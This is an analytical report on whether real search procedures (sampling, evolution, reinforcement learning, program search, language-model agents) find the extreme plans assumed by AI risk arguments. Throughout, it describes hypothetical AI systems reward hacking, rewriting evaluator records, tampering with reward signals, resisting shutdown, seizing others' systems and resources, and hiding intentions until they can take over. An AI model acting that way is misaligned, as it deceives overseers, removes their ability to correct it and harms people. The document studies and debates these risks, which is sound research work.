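# Do real search procedures find the extreme plans that AI risk arguments describe?

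## The arguments and the kinds of search they assume

Many arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) begin with a designer who gives a machine an objective slightly different from what people want. A capable machine then looks for ways to score well on that objective, and the highest-scoring way turns out to be one the designer would have forbidden. In the worst versions, the machine kills everyone. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued along these lines since at least the 2000s, mostly through thought experiments. Several of the best known assume a machine that examines every possible course of action and takes the one with the highest score. No real system does that, which raises the question of how much the arguments depend on this assumption.

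Suppose a parcel company wants satisfied customers. Satisfaction is hard to measure, so the company scores each plan for its vans by the share of parcels that its tracking database lists as on time. A genie told to maximize this score would consider every possible way to raise it, including improving the routes, editing the database and sabotaging the traffic that delays the vans. If editing the database scored highest, the genie would certainly do it. An ordinary optimization program would start from this week's routes, try a few thousand variations and keep the best one it found. If it could vary only the order of the stops, it would never edit the database. A program that could vary more might or might not find that option.

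A plan is anything a search can select, such as a sequence of actions, a policy (a rule that links situations to actions), a program or a design. The proxy is the measurable objective that the search optimizes, here the on-time share, which stands in for what the designers want. The evaluator is whatever scores the plans, such as a reward function, a suite of software tests, a learned model or a human judge. Exhaustive search, or "argmax" in mathematical shorthand, considers every possible plan and returns the one with the highest score, as the genie does.

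Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means scoring well on the proxy in a way the designers did not intend. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, in *Extinction Risks from AI*, connect it to Goodhart's law, the idea from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An extreme plan is the serious case of reward hacking, in which a plan scores very well by means the designers did not intend and would not accept.

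### The classic arguments

The best-known genie in this literature is the "Outcome Pump" in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), a device that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. Its owner's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, so the owner sets the pump to favour futures in which she is farther from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the owner forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

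The pump lets a future unfold and then either keeps it or resets, with a reset probability that depends on the score. It does not compare all futures and pick the best. If the reset probability is 99% for heads and 1% for tails, a fair coin lands tails at odds of 99 to 1. The chance of ending up in a given future is proportional to its ordinary probability multiplied by its chance of not being reset. Yudkowsky's second example is a machine that spits out money, with a reset probability of 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100. The $100 future is ten times as likely to be kept, so it is the more likely result only if its ordinary probability is more than a tenth of the $10 future's. If a wish is too improbable, the device breaks.

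So even this genie is subject to a base rate, the probability that a search procedure proposes a given exploit before any reward has favoured it. A gas explosion in a burning building has a reasonably high base rate. The story needs a plan that is fairly likely, scores well and had not occurred to the owner, but it need not be the best plan. Yudkowsky's general conclusion, that no wish is safe unless it contains the whole of human morality, requires much more of the search. It would have to find whatever gap the wisher leaves, however obscure, and a weak pump with a long list of prohibitions might run for years without finding one. In a note of May 2024, Yudkowsky added that the example is not about an AI and that its point is the complexity of human values. Read that way, it is an argument about what a safe goal must contain rather than what a search will find.

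The argument that depends most on reaching the optimum appeared on Arbital, a wiki that hosted much of Yudkowsky's later writing on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. According to Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, most utility functions (rules that assign a number to each outcome) that people might write down reach their maximum at a "weird extreme" of the space of solutions. Bill Hibbard had suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile. Yudkowsky replied that the result would be a universe tiled with microscopic smiling faces, since a fixed stock of matter yields the most smiles when each one is as small as possible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the general point that maximizing some variables tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values. Ambiguity alone would be less of a worry, because an object picked at random from everything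 that technically counts as a smile might be an ordinary smile, while the top-scoring object will not be.

Taken literally, this is a claim about where the maximum lies, and a search that stops well short of the maximum may never come near it. But the smile example doesn't require exhaustive search. Halving the size of the smiles doubles their number, whatever size they start at, so a search that makes only small improvements also moves toward tiny smiles. Each batch of smaller smiles is a stepping stone, an intermediate plan that already earns more reward and so leads a step-by-step search onward. Seizing a factory to make the smiles is different, because a partly completed seizure probably earns no reward.

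Arbital's other example is a machine that must fill a cauldron. The designer, wary of floods, assigns a score of 1 for four or more buckets of water and 0 for anything less. A machine that maximizes its expected score will still send more and more helpers with more and more buckets, because that raises the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. Only a maximizer, or something close to one, would do this for a gain of 0.09 percentage points. Suppose instead that the machine accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Arbital replies that flooding the room also passes, and that a single strongly optimizing stage inside the system, even one that only tries to save disk space, could tip the choice toward the flood. This is a weaker claim, because it means only that the machine could flood the room, not that it will. How often it would do so depends on where its candidate plans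 come from. Arbital also grants that the problem is much less severe for less advanced agents.

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* expresses the worry in symbols. Let U be the proxy and V the programmer's own standard of goodness. The programmer considers a few plans, finds that π₁ has the highest expected U among them and is also good by V, and concludes that a U-maximizer would be good to build. But the AI searches a larger set, which contains an attainable plan π₀ with E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁] and a far lower V. For example, in 2009 the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed gain in the compression of sensory data as a moral goal for AI because he thought it would motivate art and science. Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that the AI would score higher on this goal by building a box that encrypts very regular data and then reveals the key.

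π₀ only has to rank above π₁, and the search has to find it. Despite its name, π₀ does not have to be a maximum. An exhaustive search will find π₀ because it evaluates every plan in the set, but whether any other search will find it is an empirical question.

The argument in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* assumes the least about the search. In its example, programmers have told an AI to make people happy, and they notice it planning to give people heroin. When they penalize heroin, it switches to cocaine. When they penalize the known drugs, it turns to inventing a new one, then to paying humans to administer heroin, then to an advertising campaign. The stated preconditions are loose. The AI may choose actions by their consequences, or it may run some other search that "may happen upon" a similar plan when the first is blocked. The setting must have too many neighbouring plans for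 anyone to list, and the programmers must lack a complete definition of what they value. Tic-tac-toe doesn't qualify, since anyone can check nine squares. Tax law would, and people who lose a profitable loophole often find a similar one. These substitutions require only that there be good plans close to old ones, which a search that moves in small steps is well suited to find. The story requires more of the search at the end, when the AI becomes too capable for anyone to edit and rewires human brains for permanent bliss.

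Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, named this kind of failure perverse instantiation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). John Danaher retells Bostrom's version of the smile example in a summary on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. An AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces into a grin. If it is forbidden to interfere directly with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. A passage from the book, reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, describes an AI that must make its project's sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers and earns money until it is clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would do the job "more fully and reliably". To fit that phrase, a plan only has to work better than helpful answers and money. A few lines later, Bostrom writes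 that the AI will take the action if it will "maximally realize" the goal, which implies exhaustive search. The AI's switch to electrodes requires only that it find a better plan, which it can do if its search strength rises. Search strength means how far a procedure can move beyond typical plans toward high-scoring ones, whether through more samples, more training, a larger model or longer thinking.

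In Bostrom's paperclip case, as summarized by Katja Grace in *Superintelligence 12* (2014), an AI has the goal of making exactly ten paperclips. It makes them, then keeps consuming resources because a little more certainty that there are ten is always worth something to it. The argument requires a true maximizer, which ranks any gain in probability, however tiny, above stopping. A search that ends when its time runs out, or that cannot distinguish a gain of one in a billion from noise, makes ten paperclips and stops.

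Steve Omohundro's (2007) argument in *The Basic AI Drives* starts from the ordinary usefulness of staying switched on and having resources, and does not depend on the goal being strangely worded. A "drive" is a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) works through the standard example, a chess robot that gets utility for winning games against good players. The robot resists being unplugged because it can't win games while it is off. It breaks into computers to get more computing power and robs banks to pay for chess books and tutors, since these would help it win. It also improves its own code, and it guards its utility function against changes because a version of itself that cared about checkers would play less chess.

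A fairly modest planner could work out that an unplugged robot wins no games, since this takes comparing just two plans. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalized the idea as instrumental convergence, the claim that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal and that more intelligent agents are likelier to recognize them. The step from "more computing power would help" to "break into a computer" is larger. The search has to include actions outside chess, and it has to rank breaking in above asking the owner for a better machine. Omohundro expects violence because nothing in the chess utility function gives murder a negative weight. That missing penalty matters only if the search considers plans that include murder, and some critics deny that a chess program's goal means anything outside the space of chess moves (e.g. Responsible Intelligent Systems, *The fantasies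 around basic AI drives*, 2018).

Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, gives a formula for a perfectly rational agent. For each available action, the agent adds up the utility of every possible future sequence of observations, weighted by its probability, and it takes the action with the largest total. With S possible observations, A possible actions and N time steps, computing this directly takes on the order of N × S^N × A^N operations, which is 10²¹ when all three are ten. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, bases an objection on the same intractability. Omohundro had recognised the problem, but he argued that designers will build the best approximation their computers allow, that sufficiently powerful approximations still show all the drives, and that weaker ones will work to become stronger. His argument therefore depends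 on how powerful an approximation must be to show the drives.

Kovarik and colleagues identify the same gap. They define a hypothesis that virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme", ends in human extinction. They call this the weak version because it concerns only the limit of unlimited optimization, and they distinguish it from a quantitative version that would estimate how much optimization it takes to cause harm. They take no position on whether even the weak version is true. People deciding what to do about actual machines need the quantitative version.

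### How five real procedures search

In a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009, *AGI-08 Talk*) argued that evolution and markets can only act on weaknesses that some competitor is currently exploiting, whereas a self-improving AI would consider every possible vulnerability. Most working search procedures resemble evolution in this respect, because they can favour only what they have already tried.

Random sampling, the simplest kind of search, draws plans from a fixed distribution, scores each one and keeps the best. The parcel company might generate 5,000 random route sheets and use the one that scores best. This will turn up any plan with a reasonable base rate, but probably not one with a base rate of one in a million. Later draws are no more likely to be good than earlier ones, because the procedure doesn't use the scores to choose what to try next. It also doesn't have to build a plan up through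 partial versions that each score well, so a bizarre plan that works only when complete is as easy to find as a sensible plan with the same probability. The Outcome Pump is a sampler of this type with an enormous number of draws.

Evolutionary search adds memory by building each generation of candidates from the best of the last. It scores a population, discards the poor candidates, copies the good ones with random changes, sometimes splices two together, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of generations. The search can end up very far from its starting point, with designs no engineer would have drawn, because random changes don't favor normal designs. But it tends to miss plans whose intermediate versions score worse than the starting point. If a new depot system improves deliveries only when twelve changes are made together, and any six of them make deliveries worse, the search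 discards the half-built versions. The encoding is a stricter limit, because a search whose candidates are all orderings of stops can't produce a database edit, however many generations it runs.

Reinforcement learning trains a single policy, usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The policy acts, the evaluator returns a reward, and the training algorithm shifts the weights so that actions followed by unusually high reward become more probable. In the simplest version, each update is the product of a step size, the reward minus the average reward, and the direction in weight space that makes the chosen action more likely. Because the update uses only actions the policy took, it doesn't directly reinforce an exploit that never occurs during training. Such an exploit can still become more likely by accident when the network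 learns something similar, since all behaviour shares the same weights. An exploit that does occur, even rarely, can quickly become common if it earns a high reward. The method tends to miss anything it can reach only through a long stretch of unrewarded behaviour, so designers often add randomness to help it explore.

Program search looks for code that passes a set of tests. Some versions list short programs in order of length, others mutate existing code, and newer ones have a language model write the candidates. The tests are the evaluator, so all programs that pass them score equally, whatever they do on inputs the tests don't cover. The search can reach many kinds of program. A candidate could solve the problem, look up the expected answers in a stored table, or, where file permissions allow it, overwrite the tests. Pass-or-fail scoring gives little credit for partial progress, so these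 methods tend to find programs that are short or close to the code they started from, and to miss long programs whose parts pass no tests on their own.

A language model agent searches differently from the others. The model is a neural network that developers first train to predict human text and then usually train further with reinforcement learning. As an agent, it can also use tools to run commands, read files or browse the web. It proposes a plan, acts on it, reads the result and revises. It may try only a few dozen plans where evolution would try millions, but its prior, the set of tendencies it has before the search begins, guides which ones it tries. That prior comes from a vast record of people solving problems, which includes manuals on breaking into computers and accounts of exam cheating, along with plenty of disapproval of both.

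This prior changes which plans are hard to reach. An agent can think through a ten-step plan even if the first nine steps earn nothing, which would stop an evolutionary search. The plans it tends to miss are probably those that resemble nothing people have written about, which random mutation might find by luck. The agent's search space is also far larger than a list of delivery stops, since it includes roughly anything a person could do at a keyboard with the same permissions. Its behaviour also results from two searches, because training searched over weights before the agent began to search over plans.

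### Five levels of extremity

Extreme plans would differ enormously in their effects on the world. This report introduces the five-level scale below so that a video-game exploit isn't counted as evidence of a takeover plan. The scale is not an established one in the literature. The invented examples all involve the parcel company and its on-time score.

1. Unintended play within the rules. The dispatch program quotes every customer a three-week delivery window, and almost nothing is late.
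2. Use of environment bugs. The traffic simulator in which the program tests its routes mistakenly gives a negative travel time to any van that reverses onto the ring road. The program fills its schedule with reversing vans.
3. Interference with the evaluator. The program rewrites the delivery times in the tracking database, so that late parcels count as punctual.
4. Taking access or resources beyond the task. The program finds an administrator's password in a shared folder, logs in to a rival carrier's system and takes its loading slots.
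5. Seeking large-scale power. The program gains control of the region's roads and ports and disables every means of changing its instructions, because whoever commands all the traffic need never have a late van.

The scale ranks plans by the means they use, not by how much harm they do. The Outcome Pump's plan kills the mother, but it is at level 1 because it breaks none of the rules its owner set. Higher levels usually require a wider space of plans and a longer chain of steps, but a higher-level plan is not always harder. If the database is open to anyone, rewriting it may be easier than finding a bug in the simulator.

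Omohundro's chess robot example covers the upper levels of the scale. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro pointed out that a robot with the goal of raising its internal count of wins could skip chess and simply increment the counter, which is level 3. Robbing a bank to pay for chess tutors is level 4. Permanently stopping the people who might unplug it, then expanding into space for more resources, is level 5. A real program that tampered with its own counter would confirm the first of these, but the bank robbery and the expansion into space would still be conjectures.

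## Theorems about agents that find the best plan

Omohundro and Bostrom reasoned informally about what a very capable agent would do. Other researchers have since formalized parts of that reasoning by proving theorems about small, fully specified models. In most of these models, the agent finds the best plan by assumption, so the proofs show what the best plan looks like but not whether a particular search would find it.

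### Keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning. Each process has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a probability of reaching each next state after each action. A reward function gives every state a number, and a discount rate makes later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy yields a higher discounted total reward.

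"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It measures a state's power by how well an optimal agent starting there would do, averaged over many possible reward functions. (The full formula also subtracts the reward for the starting state and rescales the total.) Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down is stuck in one state, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can move freely between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With nine states its power would be 9/10, and with 99 it would be 99/100.

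A small example from Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, shows how the main theorem works. In a simplified game of Pac-Man, a player who goes left runs into a ghost and dies. A player who goes right can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 points, in some order. There are six possible orders:

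| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Going right is optimal in four of the six cases because two of the three endings are on the right. The count is the same for any three different numbers. Mathematicians call the full set of rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. Turner and colleagues prove that if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, then, under some conditions on which states the agent can reach, at least half of the relevant rearrangements favour the action with more options. They also prove that agents maximizing their long-run average reward tend not to end up in any particular state that they can never leave. Models often represent shutdown as such a state, and in those models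 these agents tend to avoid it.

Turner and colleagues build optimality into their definitions. They use optimal policies as a formal stand-in for "highly intelligent agents" and count an action as a tendency if it is optimal for most reward functions, however small its advantage. In the example above, going from nine states to 99 adds only 0.09 to an agent's power, a difference that a search with noisy estimates might not detect. They acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. They also conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but their proofs cover only staying alive and keeping options open, which is far short of level 5.

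### Features the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when a robot gradually changes the world to raise a proxy that depends on only some of the things people care about. They describe the world as a list of attributes. People want more of each one, but a resource limit prevents them from all rising at once.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each attribute has a numerical value, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The true benefit is the sum of all four values, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with 3 for each of those and about 6.4 for each of the others, for a true benefit of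 18.8. As it shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the true benefit rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. After that, the proxy keeps rising but the true benefit falls. At the proxy's maximum, revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being are zero, and the true benefit is 14.1.

The omitted attributes end up at their minimum because, if one were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on something in the proxy. That minimum might be tolerable, but the main theorem gives conditions under which it is disastrous. Roughly, any sufficiently large change to the world must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This happens, for instance, if increasing each attribute brings steadily less benefit for the resources used. Then optimizing an incomplete proxy will eventually push the benefit below any given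 level, however low, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The theorem assumes what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call complete optimization, which means that the proxy eventually approaches its highest possible value, or grows without limit if it has none. The robot can get there in small steps and by any algorithm, so the search needn't be exhaustive, but it can't stop early or get stuck. In the recommendation example, people become worse off than they were at the start only when the proxy passes 12.8, about 91% of its maximum. A search too weak to reach that point would have left them better off. If the system had started closer to the ideal balance, the harm would have begun sooner.

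Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that limited optimization can be safe in their model. Suppose a person regularly updates the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources those attributes use. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough between updates, each round leaves people better off, until too many attributes matter equally for the proxy to cover them all.

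### Intervening in the reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealized agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. Suppose the parcel company sends its dispatch program a high reward whenever customers are satisfied, and the program has to work out what the reward depends on. It could depend on customer satisfaction or on the number that arrives at the program's input. Every reward so far fits both explanations. If the program raised the number at its input while customers were unhappy, it would still receive a high reward, which fits only the explanation about the input. No observation could rule that explanation out, because the program learns about its reward only by receiving it. An agent that acts on this explanation has an incentive to take control of the signal, which is interference with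 the evaluator, or level 3.

The researchers concluded in an article for The Conversation that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". That conclusion requires a further step from level 3 to level 5. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) supplies one by arguing that people would shut down an agent they caught tampering, so a clever agent would hide its intentions until it had a workable plan to take over.

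An ideal agent thinks of the explanation about the input, sees what it could gain, and finds a way to intervene. A real one might fail at any of these steps. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that a simple reinforcement learner may merely associate high reward with the actions people want. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) separates an agent's incentive to rewrite its reward program from its ability to find out how. It argues that an advanced learning system could in principle find out how, since humans can see how such exploits work. This argument supports the possibility of tampering but doesn't estimate how often it would happen. Researchers also dispute whether training an agent with rewards makes it care about reward at all. In 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*,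 the post behind the power-seeking theorem, calling its picture of reward "cripplingly unrealistic".

### Optimization taken to the limit

Kovarik and colleagues assume an agent capable of arbitrarily powerful optimization. They set out a four-step argument for a hypothesis they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. First, people will specify their values imperfectly, because concepts like happiness are hard to define in physical terms. Second, an agent with a slightly wrong goal will have reason to disrupt its environment, since it could use almost anything as a resource. Third, enough disruption would kill everyone, because humans depend on that environment. Fourth, restrictions won't hold a sufficiently powerful agent, which could work through people, build other agents, dismantle the restrictions or do something nobody had foreseen.

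The last two steps depend on how powerful the agent is. A weak optimizer with the same wrong goal might disrupt very little and stay within its restrictions.

Kovarik and colleagues describe what a mathematical model would need in order to test the argument. It can't take "humans" or "harm" as given, because the argument depends on how hard these are to define. The agent must be able to take apart nearly anything in the model, human extinction must be a possible outcome, and there must be at least one way around the restrictions. For a rigorous proof, experts must also be able to find near-optimal strategies and show that they are near-optimal.

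Few models could meet all these demands. Pac-Man is simple enough to analyse but doesn't include humanity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example treats the well-being of a community as a single number, so it can't show whether an agent would misunderstand well-being. The real world has everything the argument is about, but nobody can compute optimal strategies for it. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk even if it is real.

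More recently, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) studied the same limit in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They argue that pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to end in catastrophe once an agent is sufficiently capable, and they give formal conditions for this. They also observe that most known reward hacking is benign and that designers can typically fix it by changing the objective.

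### Decision-makers that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption that the agent finds the best policy. They consider any decision-making procedure that takes an adjustable input, such as a reward function, and produces outcomes with certain probabilities. A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the input can redirect it from the first set to the second. In the Pac-Man example, this means that whenever the procedure favours death, swapping the rewards for death and the cherry must make it favour survival.

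A perfect maximizer can be redirected in two ways, by swapping the reward for death with the reward for either the cherry or the apple. Two of the six reward functions lead it to die. Each swap turns both of these into reward functions that lead it to survive, and the four results are all different, so at least four favour survival. In general, if there are n ways to redirect the procedure, and they all produce different inputs that are allowed, then at least n times as many rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

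This proof also applies to agents that don't always choose the best outcome. Turner and Tadepalli prove that their result covers any procedure whose choices are determined by the expected utility of the outcomes. For example, a player might be three times as likely to choose an ending for every five extra points it offers. The chance of death is then 69% when death is worth ten points, 23% when it is worth five and 8% when it is worth nothing, so survival is more likely than death in the same four cases as before. If five extra points make an ending only one and a half times as likely, the chances of death become 47%, 32% and 21%, and survival is more likely in all six cases. A player who ignores the points and picks an ending at random survives two times out of three.

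The result doesn't cover a procedure that always goes left, since no change to the rewards can redirect it. It also matters whether the agent chooses between outcomes or between actions. Turner and Tadepalli compare choosing a random outcome to driving to a random destination, and choosing random actions to turning the steering wheel at random. A player who flips a coin between left and right dies half the time, however many kinds of fruit are on the right.

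This distinction makes the limits of search relevant again. Suppose a program tries random sequences of button presses, and one sequence in a million reaches the cherry and one in a million reaches the apple. After 1,000 tries, it has about a 0.2% chance of having found either. It will almost always die under all six reward functions, so it is not retargetable, even though it always keeps the best sequence it has found.

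Turner and Tadepalli give the real example of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which players must get past many traps before they earn any points. DQN, a well-known reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, could not learn to leave the first room. Changing the rewards for items elsewhere could not get it to leave, because it never reached them. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores far better, can find those items and remember how to get back to them, so changing the rewards is much more likely to change where it goes. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable in general. In 2022 they wrote that the reason reinforcement learning agents did not resist shutdown was that they could not learn such complex sequences of actions, not that they lacked an incentive.

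So the theorem does not require optimality, but it still assumes an agent that can find the outcomes in question. It also relies on a way of counting goals in which each rearrangement counts once, regardless of how likely designers are to choose it or training is to produce it.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that counting goals can support predictions about AI takeover. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) distinguishes what would help an agent from what the agent will do. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Predicting a catastrophe requires showing that many agents would pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity. But Turner and colleagues' theorem is about avoiding shutdown and keeping options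 open. An agent could want to keep its options open to save whales, and getting rid of humans might even reduce its options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

Another objection is that designers could remove the incentive by changing how they represent shutdown. They could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If the Pac-Man player could choose between the cherry, the apple and ten Dreamland states, Dreamland would contain the best ending in ten out of every twelve rearrangements. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would now go to Dreamland.

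Whether survival has a majority depends on which states count as similar. A defender might reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are nearly the same and value them alike. Dreamland would then count as a single ending and be best in only two of six rearrangements. But the cherry and the apple might also count as one ending, and then survival would no longer have a majority. Someone has to decide which states are similar, and the retargetability theorem can't be used to decide this because it requires every rearranged reward function to be among those allowed.

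Thorstad's third objection is that rearranged goals have no effect on an agent that doesn't have them. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut itself down, however many rearrangements of those numbers would make it do otherwise. The claim that the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other goals would need a separate argument. Someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of that person's values would favour a crime, but that doesn't make a crime likely.

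An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), makes a related objection to a 2015 theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. In their model, an agent adds up the utility of many regions of the universe. If taking resources from one region would let the agent gain more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there, every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. Thorstad replies that designers choose how much weight the agent gives the region where humans live, and that if the weight is high, the agent will bring resources in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had anticipated part of this reply. They argued that their agent would still rearrange the human region to suit its own measure of value, which might not be what the humans want.

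The best reply to Thorstad accepts that some goals are more likely than others. Turner and colleagues agree, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Training also gives an agent feedback only on situations that come up. People learn from a lifetime among other people that robbing old ladies is wrong. But an AI system in training doesn't take over a country and get a low score for it, so how it values that outcome depends on how it generalizes from ordinary cases. If it generalizes badly, its values could be wrong in many different ways, and the counting argument gives some reason to think most of them would favor seeking power.

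Thorstad expects systems with broad training to generalize fairly well. As an illustration, he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Unlike GPT-4o, the agents in the theorems have no moral knowledge unless it is in their reward function. But one answer in a conversation is weak evidence about what a model would do after a long search for high scores. The theorems give a reason to check what goals training produces, but they don't show how likely those goals are to be dangerous.

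### How much a maximizer can lose

None of this means that maximizing a proxy is always dangerous. Let V(π) be the true value of a plan π and U(π) its proxy score, measured on the same scale. Suppose the proxy is never wrong by more than e, so that |U(π) − V(π)| ≤ e for every plan. Let π_U be the plan with the highest proxy score and π_V the plan with the highest true value. The loss from choosing π_U is

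V(π_V) − V(π_U) = [V(π_V) − U(π_V)] + [U(π_V) − U(π_U)] + [U(π_U) − V(π_U)].

The outer brackets are errors in the proxy, so each is at most e. The middle bracket can't be positive, because no plan has a higher proxy score than π_U, so the loss is at most 2e. If the parcel company's on-time score is always within three points of true customer satisfaction, the genie that considers every plan can lose the company at most six points of satisfaction. A search that stops d points short of the highest proxy score loses at most 2e + d, so in this situation a stronger search gives a better guarantee.

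By the same bound, if a maximizer loses 60 points, the proxy must be wrong by at least 30 points on either the plan it chose or the best plan. When the best plan is an ordinary one that the proxy scores accurately, the whole loss comes from overrating the chosen plan. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, an omitted attribute can fall arbitrarily far without affecting the proxy, so no fixed e bounds the proxy's error on every plan. They also prove that if the robot leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, a suitable proxy has no error, and any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true benefit.

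The top-scoring plan can be worthless even when the average error is small. Suppose there are a million plans and the company's score is exactly right for all but one of them, a database edit that scores 100 and is worth nothing. The average error is 0.0001 points, but the genie picks the edit if every other plan scores below 100. A program that draws 5,000 of the plans at random has only a 0.5% chance of drawing the edit. How fast this danger grows with more search depends on how common large errors are among high-scoring plans. That frequency also matters for quantilizers, proposed systems that choose at random from the high-scoring plans instead of always taking the top one.

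## The dispute over how real systems come up with plans

Most of the theorems assume an agent that already finds the best plan. Some writers think the danger remains without such an agent, because almost any plan that achieves something very difficult would be dangerous, whoever proposes it. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes this case with a thought experiment in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He imagines taking every plan that someone could write in a formal language, keeping only those that would succeed in inventing fast whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer), and drawing one at random, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn. He thinks carrying out the drawn plan would very probably kill everyone.

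The argument has four steps:

1. Some goals are so hard that any successful plan must build up a great deal of knowledge and technology.
2. Most successful plans also gather resources and remove threats, since both make success likelier. People could build a rival AI, which makes them a threat, and their bodies, food and air are resources. So most successful plans are disastrous.
3. AI systems come up with plans in a way that resembles drawing at random from the successful ones.
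4. A system that can achieve such a goal will therefore probably choose a disastrous plan.

Most of the dispute concerns step 3, because a critic can accept that the space of plans is full of disasters and still deny that a machine will pick one.

### How hard the goal has to be

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (Arnold, 2022) paraphrases a conversation between Raymond Arnold and the alignment researcher John Wentworth about an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Someone asks the oracle for 100 plans to cure cancer and expects about half to be reasonable. Wentworth replies that most plans don't work, that most plans that do work involve acquiring power, and that most ways of acquiring power are bad for people. Part of the reason is that a description of human values is much longer than an instruction to do whatever achieves the goal. If consideration for people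 adds 20 bits to a plan, and each bit halves the plan's probability, the considerate version is about a million times less likely.

In a comment on the dialogue, the AI researcher Richard Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for every task, but it clearly fails for chess, since programs beat grandmasters without harming anyone. Ngo guessed that it also fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Whether the argument holds for curing cancer must therefore depend on something other than its structure.

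Other commenters answered that chess programs are safe because their designers confined them to chess moves, whereas a general system with the same task might acquire a better chess program or drug its opponent. Ngo replied that a very capable agent might misbehave on almost any task, and that safety depends on whether the first system able to do a useful task has to be that kind of agent.

Nate Soares of MIRI argued in the same comments that it often does, because nobody can write out a complete plan for a hard project in advance. A plan covering ten experiments in a row, each with five possible results, would need almost ten million branches. A workable plan is more likely to include a reasoner that looks at each result and decides what to do next. Soares allowed that a cure for cancer might be an exception, if a huge amount of fast trial and error could find one. But when a plan depends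 on a reasoner, its safety depends on how that reasoner chooses, and listing the possible plans doesn't show how it will choose.

### Which plans a system proposes

Alex Turner, the lead researcher on the power-seeking theorem, has become a persistent critic of this kind of argument. Turner argues that we can't use the claim that "most successful plans are dangerous" to predict what a machine will do without assuming how likely it is to propose each plan. Bensinger makes one such assumption by favoring short plans. A system with an aversion to lying would propose different plans from one that hated people, even if both had the same task. Turner also distinguishes Bensinger's claim, which is about most *plans* that achieve a single goal, from instrumental convergence, which is about most *goals*.

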